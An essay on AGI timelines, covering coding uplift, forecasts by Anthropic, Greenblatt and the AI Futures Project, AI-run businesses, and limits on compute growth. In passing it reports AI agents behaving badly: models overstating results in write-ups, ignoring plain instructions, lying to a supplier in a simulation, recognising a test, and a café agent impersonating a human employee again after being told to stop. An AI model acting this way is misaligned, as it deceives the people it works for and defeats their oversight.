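U is today's coding uplift, V is the uplift at which AI could replace all the programmers, and D is the number of months it takes for uplift minus one to double. Kokotajlo estimated U at 2, V at 20 and D at 5 months. With those values, uplift minus one has to double 4.25 times, which takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

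An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves only the gain from AI. Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup from automating part of a job, provides another reason to subtract one. If AI does a share p of the work instantly, uplift minus one equals p / (1 − p), the odds that AI does any given part of the job. At an uplift of 2, AI does half the work, and at 20 it does 95%.

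A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a programmer who works 20 times as fast is still a programmer, and that a company without programmers would need AI that works alone. One reply was that AI will take over coding gradually, so uplift shows how close it is to doing everything. The objection is sound, since a company would still keep some staff for the remaining 5% of the work. But raising V from 20 to 100 in the formula would make the date only a year later.

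A larger problem is that nobody knows today's uplift. The table keeps Kokotajlo's other two numbers and changes only that one.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Bottom of METR's recent range | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | Top of METR's recent range | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |

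The full model lets growth speed up as AI takes over more of the work. When the model was anchored to uplift, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was October 2027, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by November 2026 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after May 2031.

The authors also extended the trend in revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index. This gave nearly the same date as uplift and time horizons did, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. I would give this agreement little weight, because he chose the numbers for all three methods and all three start from the same recent burst of progress. The authors acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers.

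They regraded the scenario in August and found that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the rise from 65% may be because they stopped counting the predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, which had included the large miss on SWE-bench.

### Making Anthropic's forecast testable

Anthropic's forecast came from Dario Amodei, its chief executive. The "powerful AI" he described would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could use a computer as a remote worker does and work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

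Greenblatt tried to turn this into something that could fail, in his November 2025 article for Redwood Research. He argued that AI fitting the description should be able to do three things:

- carry out AI research with practically no human help
- do the remote work of research in most scientific fields, for any one company or laboratory
- do the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely

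He proposed counting the forecast as false if AI clearly could do none of these by the start of July 2027. Automated AI research is the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people inside the companies.

Greenblatt also had to guess how confident Anthropic was. In the blog post, the company wrote that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. But in the document it submitted to the government, it wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as" then, and Amodei had written in his original essay that they might take much longer. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's probability was about 50%, compared with his own of 6%.

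He thought the date required progress far faster than the trend, and that the trend itself might overstate progress. METR compares AI with good programmers, but to replace a company's engineers, AI would have to beat the best of them at their hardest tasks. AI might also take a long time to learn the last few skills. Even if AI fully automated engineering by the end of 2026, he thought powerful AI by early 2027 would still be less likely than not.

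Greenblatt took one counterargument fairly seriously and accepted that it was a reason for more uncertainty. In the 18 months or so before late 2025, AI agents went from hardly doing any software engineering to being decent at it. Someone who had watched that happen might reasonably expect another 18 months to be enough, and might distrust a trend line that had been used to make predictions for less than a year.

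Waiting until July 2027 would leave little time to act if Anthropic was right, so Greenblatt worked out what should happen before then. He took the sequence of events from *AI 2027*, in which AI fitting Anthropic's description arrives in about September 2027. He judged that the world in October 2025 was four months behind the scenario, at its June 2025 stage. The scenario takes 27 months from that stage to reach such AI, but Anthropic's date was only about 16 months away, so he compressed the timeline to 60% of its length.

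This was a natural choice, because the two forecasts are so alike. Their similarity also means that we shouldn't count them as independent opinions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Thoughts on AI 2027* had already noted that the scenario's dates were close to Amodei's. Both forecasts depend on AI speeding up AI research by a large factor within about a year.

### The milestones for 2026

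In Greenblatt's milestones, the speed-up is how much faster a company's research engineers would have to work to match the benefit the company gets from AI. A speed-up of 3 is as good as having every engineer think, type and talk three times as fast.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks AI usually completes | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 | One day | Roughly met by April |
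| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Two weeks | Met only by Anthropic's own survey, or on easily checked tasks |
| September 2026 | 5 | Many months | No good evidence that AI reached it |
| December 2026 | Engineering fully automated | Practically all | No company has reported it |

For the task lengths, Greenblatt halves METR's time horizons. This reduces Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 6, and Claude Mythos Preview's from at least 16 hours to at least 8, a working day. The March milestone was therefore only about a month late. The June milestone requires a horizon of about 160 hours on METR's tasks, which is longer than METR can measure.

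Greenblatt had expected all of 2026 to bring roughly the progress that Anthropic's forecast required by March, with a speed-up of about 1.75 in December. Progress in the spring was clearly faster than Greenblatt had expected, but it then fell behind the forecast's milestones, which require as much change in each quarter as in the whole previous year.

One part of Amodei's description came true early. He gave proving unsolved theorems as an example of what powerful AI could do, and AI was doing that regularly by autumn 2026. Anthropic deserves credit for this forecast, because many people in early 2025 would have called it absurd. But he also listed writing extremely good novels, and Greenblatt's test concerns whole jobs, which need many abilities at once.

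### What the measures of uplift show

The best-known evidence for a large speed-up comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Each engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 455* (2026) that most people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI.

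Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Eight months after that deadline, Anthropic's own figure was only "more than 80%". But the share of code AI writes is a bad measure of how much it speeds up engineers. If writing code used to take 40% of an engineer's time and AI now does 80% of it instantly, the engineer's whole job goes only about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality.

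In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If that is right, the company was ahead of the June milestone.

Outside estimates are much lower. METR's recent study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low. According to the AI Futures Project, Greenblatt privately put the speed-up of all AI research labour at 1.7. Kokotajlo put the figure for coding at 2 in August, and thought the June milestone was still unmet. His view is some evidence that the milestone was missed, because he expects automation sooner than almost anyone else who publishes forecasts.

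Uplift is hard to measure. A person can't do the same task for the first time twice, once with AI and once without. A trial can solve this by randomly choosing which tasks people may use AI for, as METR did. But programmers who rely on AI are less willing to join a study that will sometimes take it away, so the study loses the people who gain most.

Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's impressions, which vary widely. In one survey of Anthropic's staff about Opus 4.6, the reported gains ran from 30% to 700%. The groups surveyed also change. In September 2025 the median uplift was 1.25 among 30 of the company's heaviest users of its coding tool, while the figure of 4 seven months later came from a broader group. Taken at face value, these two numbers imply that uplift minus one doubled every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos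 was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend.

Staff may also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would never have spent four years of an engineer's time on these fixes, so they were worth much less than four years of work. Anthropic tried to exclude such work from its poll by asking only about projects people would have done anyway.

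Finally, speeding up engineers speeds up AI progress by a smaller amount, because experiments still have to wait for compute and people still have to choose which ones to run. Greenblatt estimates that engineers who worked ten times as fast might make AI progress only 70% faster. Under Amdahl's law, this would mean that engineering accounts for a little under half of what limits progress. If so, doubling engineers' speed would make progress about 30% faster, and quadrupling it would make progress about 50% faster. Very different estimates of uplift may therefore imply similar rates of AI progress, at least until AI takes over the rest of the research.

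### Whether AI can do the research itself

AI is already excellent at research tasks with a clear score. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 beat the best known solution in a similar contest, where the goal is to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol handled much of Luna's later training from a fairly loose instruction.

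Anthropic then tried a more open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker one's supervision. Two researchers spent a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best result possible. Claude agents closed 97% with 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

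Epoch AI's October 2026 test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, was harder. Models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found but the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores don't show whether they could have invented it.

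The contrast with Anthropic's experiment may come partly from the different human baselines. Anthropic's agents had to beat what two people did in a week. A published training method is a much higher standard, because it is one of the few successes among the many ideas researchers tried. AI that falls short of that standard may still be useful to a company, but it can't yet replace the people who find such methods.

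AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes another demanding test. The researchers gave agents the questions behind two unpublished AI studies and asked for complete papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the studies' original authors rejected both papers. The agents also ignored plain instructions about how long to explore, how often to have their work reviewed and how long the paper could be.

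These failures count more against the milestones for early 2027 than against the one for December. Greenblatt's December milestone requires AI to do the engineering, which the agents managed, at least on a small scale. Full automation of AI research, due two months later, requires judgement about what to try and which results to believe.

Anthropic has some evidence that this judgement is improving in newer models. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. This doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when they had chosen badly.

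### What a miss in 2027 would show

If AI clearly can't do any of the three things on Greenblatt's list by July 2027, that would be weak evidence for Greenblatt's view over Anthropic's. If Anthropic gave its forecast 50% and Greenblatt gave it 6%, the probability of a miss was 50% on Anthropic's view and 94% on Greenblatt's. The Bayes factor in Greenblatt's favour is then 1.9, which would raise someone's confidence in his view from 50% to 65%. If Anthropic meant 25%, the factor is 1.25. A success would be much stronger evidence, with a factor of about 8 in Anthropic's favour if it meant 50%.

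The same is true of the scenario. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 23% chance that AI would match top experts at practically all intellectual work by the end of 2027. If a sceptic gives it 2% and it doesn't happen, the result favours the sceptic by a factor of less than 1.3. It would also be almost no evidence about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2040, because people who expect either date already expect it not to happen by the end of 2027.

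How the forecasts fail would be more informative. Coding uplift might stay near 2, in which case AI would have been less useful than forecast. Or engineers might become ten times as fast while AI progress hardly sped up. That would be worse for the scenario, because it would mean that compute or human judgement had blocked the feedback on which the scenario's events in 2027 depend. Greenblatt estimates that a tenfold engineering speed-up should make progress about 70% faster, which would mean roughly 24 points a year on Epoch AI's index instead of 14. Outsiders could see a change that large within a year. Whether automated research could also make up for slower growth in compute is a question for the years after 2028.

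Treating misses as delays makes the AI 2027 scenario harder to refute. At 65% of the scenario's pace, automated coding arrives around the end of 2027, and at 50% it would arrive in late 2028. As long as the world is still on the same path at a slower speed, a later date can replace a missed one. Since August, the forecasts have also been conditional on companies going as fast as the technology allows. That makes them clearer, but a government pause or a cautious company would now excuse a miss.

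Greenblatt did better here by writing down in advance what he and Anthropic should conclude from progress in 2026. If it was faster than he expected but slower than the milestones required, he would expect powerful AI sooner and Anthropic should probably expect it later. That is roughly what happened, and he has since nearly doubled his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. Anthropic's June paper dates the stage when AI builds its own successors only as "20XX?".

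Newman thinks that people who expect an explosion and people who expect a slower, messier process will mostly agree about what happens until AI is already very strong. Lifland replied that there would be plenty of evidence before then, but that it would need careful interpretation, and he worried that people wouldn't change their minds. In his own project, for example, he and Kokotajlo share a model and most of their data, yet a reader of the August update pointed out that their forecasts had not moved closer together. The reader asked which milestones would settle the difference. Lifland agreed that the situation was "somewhat concerning" but didn't name any milestones.

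## Running shops and month-long projects as a test of general ability

Most of the evidence behind the forecasts so far comes from programming and mathematics. The strongest sceptical argument is that these two subjects are a poor sample of human work. Programs can check the answers in both, so companies can quickly improve their models through reinforcement learning. In most jobs, people first have to work out what needs doing, and the results may take months to appear. Wiblin gives the example of a chief executive, who must choose what to focus on and may never learn whether a decision was right.

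Benjamin Todd's article for 80,000 Hours gives two versions of this argument. AI may improve more slowly at long, vague work than at mathematics, or it may improve just as fast but from such a low level that another four years won't be enough. In either case AI would remain a tool. Todd adds that this could eventually slow progress everywhere. Once AI had automated all the checkable work, AI companies' revenue would stop growing, open models would catch up with the best ones, and investment in AI research would be much harder to keep raising.

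OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. But when the same model ran a simulated vending machine, it made about a quarter of what a skilled person might have. Wiblin considered weakness at messy work the only evidence from the first half of 2026 that pointed to a later date for AGI.

### Short professional tasks

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, is the least realistic of the tests Wiblin considers, although its tasks come from real jobs. Professionals from 44 occupations, including real estate broker and financial adviser, designed the tasks. They had an average of about 14 years' experience. Graders compare a model's answer with a professional's and choose the better one. At launch, graders preferred the best models' answers about 40% of the time. By July 2026, they preferred the professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's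 less than 5% of the time.

These figures aren't directly comparable, because people did the original grading and AI does it now. AI graders may score AI-written answers too highly. But less than a year earlier, AI graders also scored the human answers higher, so models have clearly improved.

GDPval leaves out the work that comes before someone can write down a clear task. A broker who produces excellent documents still has to find clients and decide which ones are worth pursuing.

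Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, arguing that many tasks aren't valuable enough to justify paying for the best models. Their own test has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, and they deliberately left out government and real estate. This selection suits someone who wants to know where new models will matter most, but GDPval's broader sample is a better guide to how close AGI is.

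### A simulated vending machine

Vending-Bench 2, created by the startup Andon Labs, tests how well a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, stock the machine and set prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the money in the bank at the end.

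Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* listed GPT-6 Astra first in September 2026, with an average of $15,515. Epoch AI cites Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

The record score has risen by about $822 a month, and at that pace it would reach the human estimate of $63,000 in mid-2031. Wiblin describes the same progress as a rise from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year. If scores kept growing tenfold a year, a model would reach the human estimate in spring 2027. A straight line fits the scores well, so 2031 is the better guess, but the scores cover too short a period to rule out 2027.

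The human figure is also only an estimate, and it depends on an odd strategy. According to Wiblin, the best approach is to persuade suppliers to sell their stock for almost nothing, then sell only high-margin items, such as family-sized bags of crisps. He thinks a sensible person would stop and work this out, which models don't do.

Wiblin also notes that some recent models did worse because their developers had trained them to behave more ethically, but that can't be the whole explanation. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the leader, never lied, while Claude Opus 5.5 lied and made only $9,235. In one run, Opus told a new supplier that its old one had charged about 21% less than Opus had really paid.

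Scores on this test also don't follow general ability closely. The table compares them with a broad index of ability from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Model | Broad index | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | $5,422 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | $15,515 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | $9,619 |

GPT-6 Astra made 61% more money than its predecessor, although the two scored the same on the index. The model with the best index score made the least money. Running a simulated business therefore seems to require something that ordinary benchmarks don't measure.

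But the difference may partly come from how models react to being tested, which isn't a factor for a real shopkeeper. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon's results, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th. It recognised the test and recalled details from the published paper about how the simulation sets demand. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

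### Projects in the real world

The AI Village removes that problem by giving models projects that involve real people, such as raising money or organising an event. Wiblin's list of its achievements is short. The models raised $2,000 for charity, attracted 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park, sold $200 worth of merchandise and recruited 39 participants for an experiment. Earlier models often forgot what they were doing and needed people to help them recover. Newer ones rarely do, but they spend too much time planning instead of acting.

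This is progress, but nobody can say how fast it is, because the projects, models and software kept changing and no human team tried the same projects with the same resources. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, raises a different objection, that such experiments take up outsiders' time, and mentions unsolicited emails from the AI Village.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

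Andon Labs also put AI in charge of two real businesses, which opened in April 2026. Anthropic, which worked with Andon on an earlier office vending machine, says such tests are useful because models will be worth more to the economy if they can work for days or weeks without human help.

Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, manages the San Francisco shop. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave it $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, pricing and suppliers, while human staff greet customers and fill the shelves.

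The founders were right to doubt the forecast. Wiblin reports that the shop's balance fell from $94,000 at opening to $64,000 after about three months, mostly because of rent. By September it was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At face value, losses slowed from about $10,000 a month to about $2,000. That would be a big improvement, but the figures are rounded and may not count the same costs.

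Wiblin thinks Luna is fairly good at daily operations but hardly considers long-term strategy. Its daily work also has gaps. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna forgot the policy it had written, then dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Another employee told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store", though he also called Luna a decent manager. If he is right, the shop's results are weaker evidence of what AI can do alone than the experiment's design suggests.

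Mona, the agent managing the Stockholm café, runs on Google's Gemini, according to PBS. It found electricity and broadband suppliers and hired two baristas. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café took about $4,700 in its first two weeks. In the same period, Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It also impersonated an Andon employee in emails to officials, then did so again under another name after Andon told it to stop.

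Wiblin puts the café's total sales at $10,378 by early summer, so weekly sales had fallen by more than half since the first fortnight. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, Mona's computing costs matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

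That last comparison sounds worse for the AI than it is, because the café's main problem is that it has hardly any customers. If a purchase is worth $6, ten of them bring in $60, and even a cheap manager would cost more than that. A human manager would probably cost several times as much.

It is hard to say how much of this is the AI's fault, because no human manager ran a similar café for comparison and most new cafés fail within a few years. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told *Fortune* (2026) that he doubted people could do much better than AI at running the company's office vending machine. But reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded the AI running another of these machines to give away all its stock, a mistake few human shopkeepers would make.

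The businesses also serve as marketing for Andon. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no other clear reason for the San Francisco shop to exist. An ordinary owner would have replaced a manager who kept losing money, but press coverage brings in curious visitors, and a funny mistake may be worth more to Andon than a good day's sales.

### A month of office work

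AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis released around July 2026, tests models on what would be a month's work in fields such as product management and industry strategy. Models have to sort through thousands of disorganised files, balance the demands of different people and produce complex documents. Wiblin reports that Claude Fable 5 did best at launch but completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time.

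As in the earlier example of a 100-step task, a model can do a lot of useful work and still score low. If each task has 30 requirements, a model that meets each one 89% of the time will complete about 3% of tasks, and a model that meets each one 98% of the time will complete 55%. A low score is therefore good evidence that AI can't yet replace the person who does the work, but weak evidence that it is many years from doing so.

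Newer models still fall short on real office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index.

### Whether the gap is closing

All these tests show that AI is worse at messy work than at structured work, and most of them show that it is improving. Wiblin's main point is that none shows whether AI is improving faster at messy work or at structured work. A rise from $1,000 to $10,000 on one test can't be compared with a rise from 40% to 95% on another.

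Human working time could in principle serve as a common unit. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI can do structured tasks that take a person 16 hours and messy tasks that take an hour. With a gap like that, the rate of improvement matters a great deal.

| Length of task AI can do | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, doubling every 4 months | 16 hours | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |
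| Messy, doubling every 4 months | 1 hour | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| Messy, doubling every 8 months | 1 hour | 2.8 hours | 8 hours |

If AI improves at the same rate on both kinds of work, it stays 16 months behind on messy tasks and could do a month of messy work (167 hours) by mid-2029, about two and a half years after the end of 2026. At half that rate, it would need about five years, until late 2031. An AI's failure to run a café today is consistent with either date.

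The best evidence for equal rates is METR's finding, cited by Todd, that AI has improved about as fast on the messier tasks in its set as on the cleaner ones. But those tasks are messy only by the standards of programming tests, and they don't involve a landlord, a late employee or a supplier who changes the terms.

Other evidence comes from work that programs can't grade. Todd reports that in March 2026 *The New York Times* found that most people preferred AI's writing to that of celebrated authors such as Cormac McCarthy. He also quotes the hedge-fund manager Ken Griffin, who dismissed AI's analysis as mostly "garbage" in January but by May was saying that AI agents did in hours or days what took people with advanced degrees in finance weeks or months. These examples count against the claim that AI can improve only where programs can check the answers. They are weaker evidence about long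 projects, because someone still has to choose the work and judge the result.

The sceptical argument combines the difficulty of checking the work with the difficulty of long tasks that need strategy. A story can be short, but it is hard to check whether it is good. Success at running a vending machine for a year is easy to check from the bank balance. AI has done better at writing stories than at running vending machines, so length and the need for strategy may be bigger obstacles than the lack of a program to check the work.

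Companies can also create feedback where it is scarce. Todd notes that it is easier to judge a strategy than to invent one, so one AI can grade another's attempts. Companies can also train models on simulations. According to Andon, a simulated year costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so 10,000 attempts would cost about $1 million, whereas nobody could run 10,000 real cafés for a year to train one model. It remains unclear how well skills from simulations and other checkable work carry over to real businesses. Wiblin says that almost four years after ChatGPT's release, outsiders still know very little about how large these spillovers are.

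### A fairer contest with human managers

Wiblin says that if an AI ran a shop at a profit and competed successfully with human managers, that would be a very strong reason to think AGI was close. One shop wouldn't be enough, because a good location or publicity from the experiment can make a mediocre manager look good.

Suppose half of all comparable cafés with human managers make a profit within two years. If AI manages as well as people, an AI-run café also has a 50% chance, while a sceptic might give it 10%. One profitable café would favour the first view by a Bayes factor of 5, and three out of three would favour it by a factor of 125, which is decisive on Jeffreys's scale. One failure would favour the sceptic's view by a factor of only 1.8. The losses in San Francisco and Stockholm are even weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because people who expect it in 2030 don't claim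 that the AI of 2026 can run a business as well as a person.

A fair contest would give human and AI managers the same budget and similar sites, and charge the AI's computing costs to its business. Customers shouldn't know whether a human or an AI manages the business. Repeating the contest with each new generation of models would also help with Wiblin's problem, since the human managers would be a fixed standard for messy work. In September 2026, Andon announced a research preview of Pion, the software behind its businesses, so that other people could run many more such experiments.

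Comparing models' results on Andon's simulation, Vending-Bench 2, with their results in real shops could show whether skills learned in simulation carry over. If models reached the human estimate on Vending-Bench 2 after training on similar simulations but still lost money in real shops, the sceptics would have good evidence that the skills don't carry over. If the same models also began to match human managers in real shops, without any training on real businesses, the sceptics' argument would be much weaker.

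## Why growth in computing power is expected to slow around 2030

AI companies have increased their computing power by spending more each year and by taking chips and electricity that other industries would have used. Neither method can continue indefinitely, and many forecasters expect both to start reaching their limits between about 2028 and 2031. This is why Benjamin Todd, writing for 80,000 Hours, expects a "moment of truth" around then. The argument depends on budgets, factories and power stations, so we can check much of it without knowing how close AGI is.

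The largest AI training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, while the world's total AI compute grows about threefold, because companies have given these runs a rising share of the total. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that a leading training run occupied about 2.5% of the world's installed AI chips, and that installed capacity grows 2.3-fold a year. If training runs kept growing 4.5-fold a year, that share would roughly double annually, passing 20% in late 2028 and 70% in 2030. No company is likely to get 70% of the world's AI chips for one model, since its rivals want them too and its own users need many of them. Growth in training runs will therefore have to slow by about 2030, even if growth in total compute does not.

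### Money

The hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer has risen 1.9-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). In March 2025 the leading system was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built for about $7 billion. If the trend continues, the leading system in June 2030 will contain two million chips and cost $200 billion.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the whole year, including $220 billion by Amazon.

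This year's total is about 2.9 times that of 2024, or growth of 1.7-fold a year. At that rate the four companies would spend about $2 trillion in 2028 and $6 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of today's American economy. Not all of this spending is for AI, but the growth clearly can't last long unless AI starts earning trillions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that chips and power would probably allow compute to keep growing at current rates until 2030, but names investment as a major reason to doubt that it will.

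### Chips

Manufacturing capacity limits how many chips even a company with unlimited money can get. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures all the leading AI chips. Until recently, phones took up the majority of its most advanced production, so AI companies could get more chips by taking capacity from phone makers. Todd writes that AI already takes about half of that production. Its share can double only once more, and after that the supply of AI chips can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories.

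Todd thinks world chip production might then grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If each generation of chips keeps getting more efficient by 30% a year, compute grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3, or 1.56, which he rounds to 1.5. To compare this with today's threefold growth, we can ask how long the same increase takes at each rate:

log 3 / log 1.56 = 2.5

At the slower rate, any given gain in compute therefore takes about two and a half times as long. A tenfold increase, for example, takes 5.2 years instead of the present 2.1.

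The 20% figure is based on the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. These machines use light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explained the calculation to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026. Chip makers have 250 to 300 EUV machines. ASML makes about 70 a year and, even if it expands aggressively, will make only slightly more than 100 a year by 2030, when chip makers should have about 700. By then, a year's output will add roughly 17% to the machines already in use. New machines are also faster than old ones, so 20% is a reasonable estimate.

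Dylan Patel also estimated how much AI compute those machines could support. Making enough of Nvidia's newest chips to use a gigawatt of power takes about 55,000 wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips. Each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, or 1.1 million passes in total. Memory and other parts bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time completes about 590,000 passes a year, so supplying a gigawatt of chips each year takes about three and a half machines. If 700 machines made only AI chips, they could supply 200 gigawatts a year.

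At the start of 2026, the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take only about a quarter of the available EUV machines. The supply of these machines therefore leaves room for several more years of large increases, but makes it very hard for computing power to keep growing exponentially.

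ASML would find it hard to make many more of its lithography machines quickly, even though AI companies have reason to pay for them. The three and a half machines needed for a gigawatt of data centre capacity cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs about $50 billion. The light source alone has to hit falling droplets of tin with a laser three times in quick succession, and ASML depends on specialised suppliers who are reluctant to expand after living through earlier booms and busts. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in a speech reported in IO+'s *ASML sees AI influencing every stage* that "there is a bottleneck", because nobody has built capacity at this scale so quickly.

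Estimates of chip supply differ greatly. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that AI data centres will reach about 370 gigawatts by 2031. Capacity would then be growing only 1.25-fold a year, compared with about 2.2-fold now, but that would still add over 70 gigawatts in a year. The research firm Enverus forecasts that AI chip production will reach only 25 gigawatts a year by 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 (EnergyNow, 2026). Enverus also estimates that AI used 20% to 25% of all EUV passes in 2025, far below Todd's figure of half. The two shares probably measure different things, since EUV machines also make memory and less advanced chips. But Enverus expects AI's share to reach only about 30% by 2030, because other customers have already reserved much of the capacity. If that is right, growth will slow sooner than Todd thinks, even though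 AI's share has more room to rise.

### Electricity

The largest training run of 2030 would need about 10 gigawatts if trends continue, more than almost any power station produces. Bengio and colleagues give a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts and think planned American construction can probably support about 10. Developers can also split a training run between several data centres, and can install solar panels and batteries or gas turbines without waiting for a grid connection. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it if they had to.

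Powering all the other chips may be harder. Todd estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028 if companies keep buying them at the current rate. Ten times as many chips would use at least 40%. Building that many power stations is possible, but regulators could block some of them and there may not be enough skilled workers.

Forecasts of how many AI chips there will be are hard to reconcile with forecasts of how much electricity AI will use. Europe 2031 forecasts 370 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide by 2031, with a little under 70% of it in the United States, so American data centres would need about 250 gigawatts. Yet in a survey cited by Bengio and colleagues, experts' median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of American electricity at the end of 2030. That is less than 40 gigawatts, since Americans use about 500 gigawatts on average. Data centres don't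 always run at full capacity, but this can't explain a gap of more than sixfold. Either the world will have far fewer AI chips than Europe 2031 forecasts, or electricity will be a much bigger problem than most of the experts thought.

### Data and researchers

A shortage of data could make chips less useful for pretraining, though it wouldn't stop companies from buying them. Epoch AI estimates that there are 10^14 to 10^15 tokens of public text written by people, and expects leading models to use all of it before 2030 if trends continue.

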